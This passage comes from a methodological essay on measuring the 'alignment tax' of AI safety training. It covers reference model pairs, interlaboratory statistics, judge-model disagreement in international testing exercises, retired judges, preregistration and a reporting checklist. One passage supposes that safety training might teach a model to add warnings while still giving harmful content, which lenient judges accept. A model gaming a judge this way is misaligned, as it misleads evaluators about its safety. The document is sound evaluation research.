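Laboratories could test for real disagreement by measuring the same pair of models, one from before safety training and one from after. The weights of both would have to be public and fixed. Each laboratory would run its usual protocol on the pair several times and publish the two scores and their difference.

A statistical model from toxicology shows how to analyze such a trial. Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki (2026), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies*, extend ISO 5725 to experiments in which laboratories measure how a response changes with dose. They allow each laboratory to have its own baseline and its own slope:

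$$Y_{ij}=(a_0+A_i)+(b_0+B_i)x_j+E_{ij}$$

For an alignment tax, the "dose" $x$ can be −½ before safety training and ½ after. The slope is then the change in score. A laboratory whose harness lowers both scores equally has an unusual baseline $A_i$, which disappears in the subtraction. A laboratory whose prompt hurts only the safety-trained version has an unusual slope $B_i$, which does not. With $n$ runs of each version, the variance of a laboratory's measured tax is

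$$\sigma_B^2+\frac{2\sigma_r^2}{n}$$

In their case study, five laboratories examined fluid from rats' lungs at four dose levels. The laboratories' baselines differed significantly for both total protein and an enzyme that leaks from damaged cells, but their slopes differed significantly only for the enzyme. If benchmark results behaved like the protein measurements, laboratories could disagree about scores and still agree about alignment taxes. We would have to run the trial to learn which case applies to AI.

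The s1 models would be a practical starting point because their weights, training data and code are public. Someone would have to publish one safety-trained version as the fixed "after" model. A second pair could be two copies of the same model. The true tax between them is zero, so any measured tax beyond the expected run-to-run variation would mean the procedure is faulty.

Regular checks on such a pair would catch problems that ordinary error bars don't reflect. Epoch AI found that one provider never received the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss, so performance was the same at low, medium and high effort. Other providers cut answers short.

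A protocol that works on the pair may fail on other models, such as one whose answer style differs from that of s1.1-32B. Developers could also tune their methods to the reference models. Using several pairs from different model families would reduce both problems but would cost more.

### Judges and agents in later trials

The institutes' second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether judges could label safety in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one judge disagreed with human annotators by more than 5% in six of the languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

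Many of the errors went in the same direction. The most common disagreement was over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these responses. This bias could distort a before-and-after comparison if safety training taught a model to add warnings without changing the rest of the answer.

Having learned from the first exercise, the teams agreed in advance on prompts for the cybersecurity tests. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that this made the results quicker to review. The annotators still found the grading rules open to interpretation and asked for more detailed ones.

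The third exercise covered AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two judges disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages. The true disagreement may be larger, because the annotators could see the judges' assessments, which may have influenced their own (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

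In the same exercise's cybersecurity tests, a higher temperature lowered one model's success rate but had little effect on the other's. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes for either model. Faults in the test environment affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, although those tasks could still be solved in other ways. A more capable version of a model might work around such faults, so their effect would not necessarily cancel out when calculating an alignment tax.

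These exercises are good evidence that small differences in procedure can lead competent laboratories to different results, and that laboratories can remove some of those procedural differences by working together. None of the three exercises measured an alignment tax, so $\sigma_B$ remains unknown.

### Cost, retired models and chosen settings

The most complete design in the table of possible improvements needs 9,504 answers from the original model and five safety-trained ones, 24 times the 396 in the original comparison. A small laboratory may not be able to afford that much testing, especially with models that reason at length.

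A more precise estimate may not be necessary. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute suggests starting from the decision that a test will inform, then running light tests to see whether a closer look is worthwhile. A developer who would accept any loss below 20 points could already use the SafeChain result, because its interval ends at 17.7. A developer with a limit of 5 points could quickly calculate that 198 questions are too few before paying for more runs.

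Pilots can also show that extra runs won't help. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, asked a hosted judge to rank ten candidate solutions to arithmetic problems. When they repeated identical requests a day later, agreement was 0.78, below the minimum of 0.99 they had set in advance. They calculate that a pilot about 2% of the study's size would have shown that their targets were out of reach. The candidates were very similar in quality, so this was close to a worst case for the judge.

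Agreement was almost the same for requests made on a single day as for requests a day apart, so the delay did not cause the disagreement. Changing providers did not solve the problem either, and running the model on a self-hosted server helped only while that server was lightly loaded. Using the same model name and version therefore does not guarantee repeatable measurements, even before the provider retires the model.

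Once a commercial judge model is retired, scores that depended on it can't be reproduced exactly. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to reproduce three benchmarks of mental health support, but could not fully reproduce one because its commercial judges were no longer available. Newer judges from the same companies gave the same responses lower scores, especially for empathy and active listening, while safety scores changed less.

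Laboratories can prepare for this by storing every response. Before a provider withdraws a judge, they can have the old and new judges label the same stored responses, estimate the shift separately for each model, and add its uncertainty to the budget. A judge with public weights avoids this problem if the laboratory preserves both the weights and the software that runs them. But if the models under test are closed, nobody can measure the tax again under a new protocol once the provider withdraws the "before" model.

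Selective choice of settings is harder to detect, because a budget covers only the settings an author reports, not those left out because they gave inconvenient results. In one test by Grynets and colleagues, the estimated effect was a gain of 23.3 points in one run and a loss of 9.3 points in a nominally identical run. An author could truthfully report either result. The testing system built by Grynets and colleagues therefore compares a difference with the range of scores from repeated runs before reporting it.

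Preregistration addresses the problem more directly. Evaluators write down and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work on the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this, along with keeping a record of every setting that evaluators tried or discarded. An outside party could go further by drawing the final prompts at random from a published list after the developer has fixed the model.

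A developer who wants to report no alignment tax can misuse a budget by assuming uncertainties so large that almost any loss becomes insignificant. Publishing the reason for each line of the budget makes this easier to challenge. It also helps to state the largest loss the interval allows, which is 17.7 points for SafeChain.

### A minimum reporting list

Much of this list follows the International Network's guidance. The requirements on paired results, training seeds and correlations are additions for alignment taxes. A paper that reports a tax should give:

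- a definition of the measurand, including whether the claim covers one checkpoint or a training method, and one prompt or many;
- the exact versions of the models before and after training, their provider or numerical format, and whether any safeguards were active;
- the training data, method, number of passes and learning rate, with the number of training seeds and the score for each;
- the benchmark version and number of questions, with the marks of both models on every question;
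- the harness version and exact code, complete prompts, few-shot examples and answer-extraction rule;
- the temperature, reasoning effort, token limit, tools and number of answers per question, with the share of answers that were cut off or unreadable;
- the paired difference and its standard error for every benchmark that the researchers ran, including those with unwelcome results;
- the safety score before and after training, the rate of unnecessary refusals, and the judge's version and full instructions;
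- the judge's agreement with human labels, measured separately for the two models;
- the uncertainty budget, with the value, type, source and correlation for each line, and a clear mark beside every assumed value;
- the expanded uncertainty, the coverage factor $k$ and the largest loss that the interval allows;
- the results on a shared reference pair, once one exists;
- the plan written before testing, and a list of all the settings that the researchers tried;
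- the stored responses, except where publishing them would spread dangerous information or expose private test questions.
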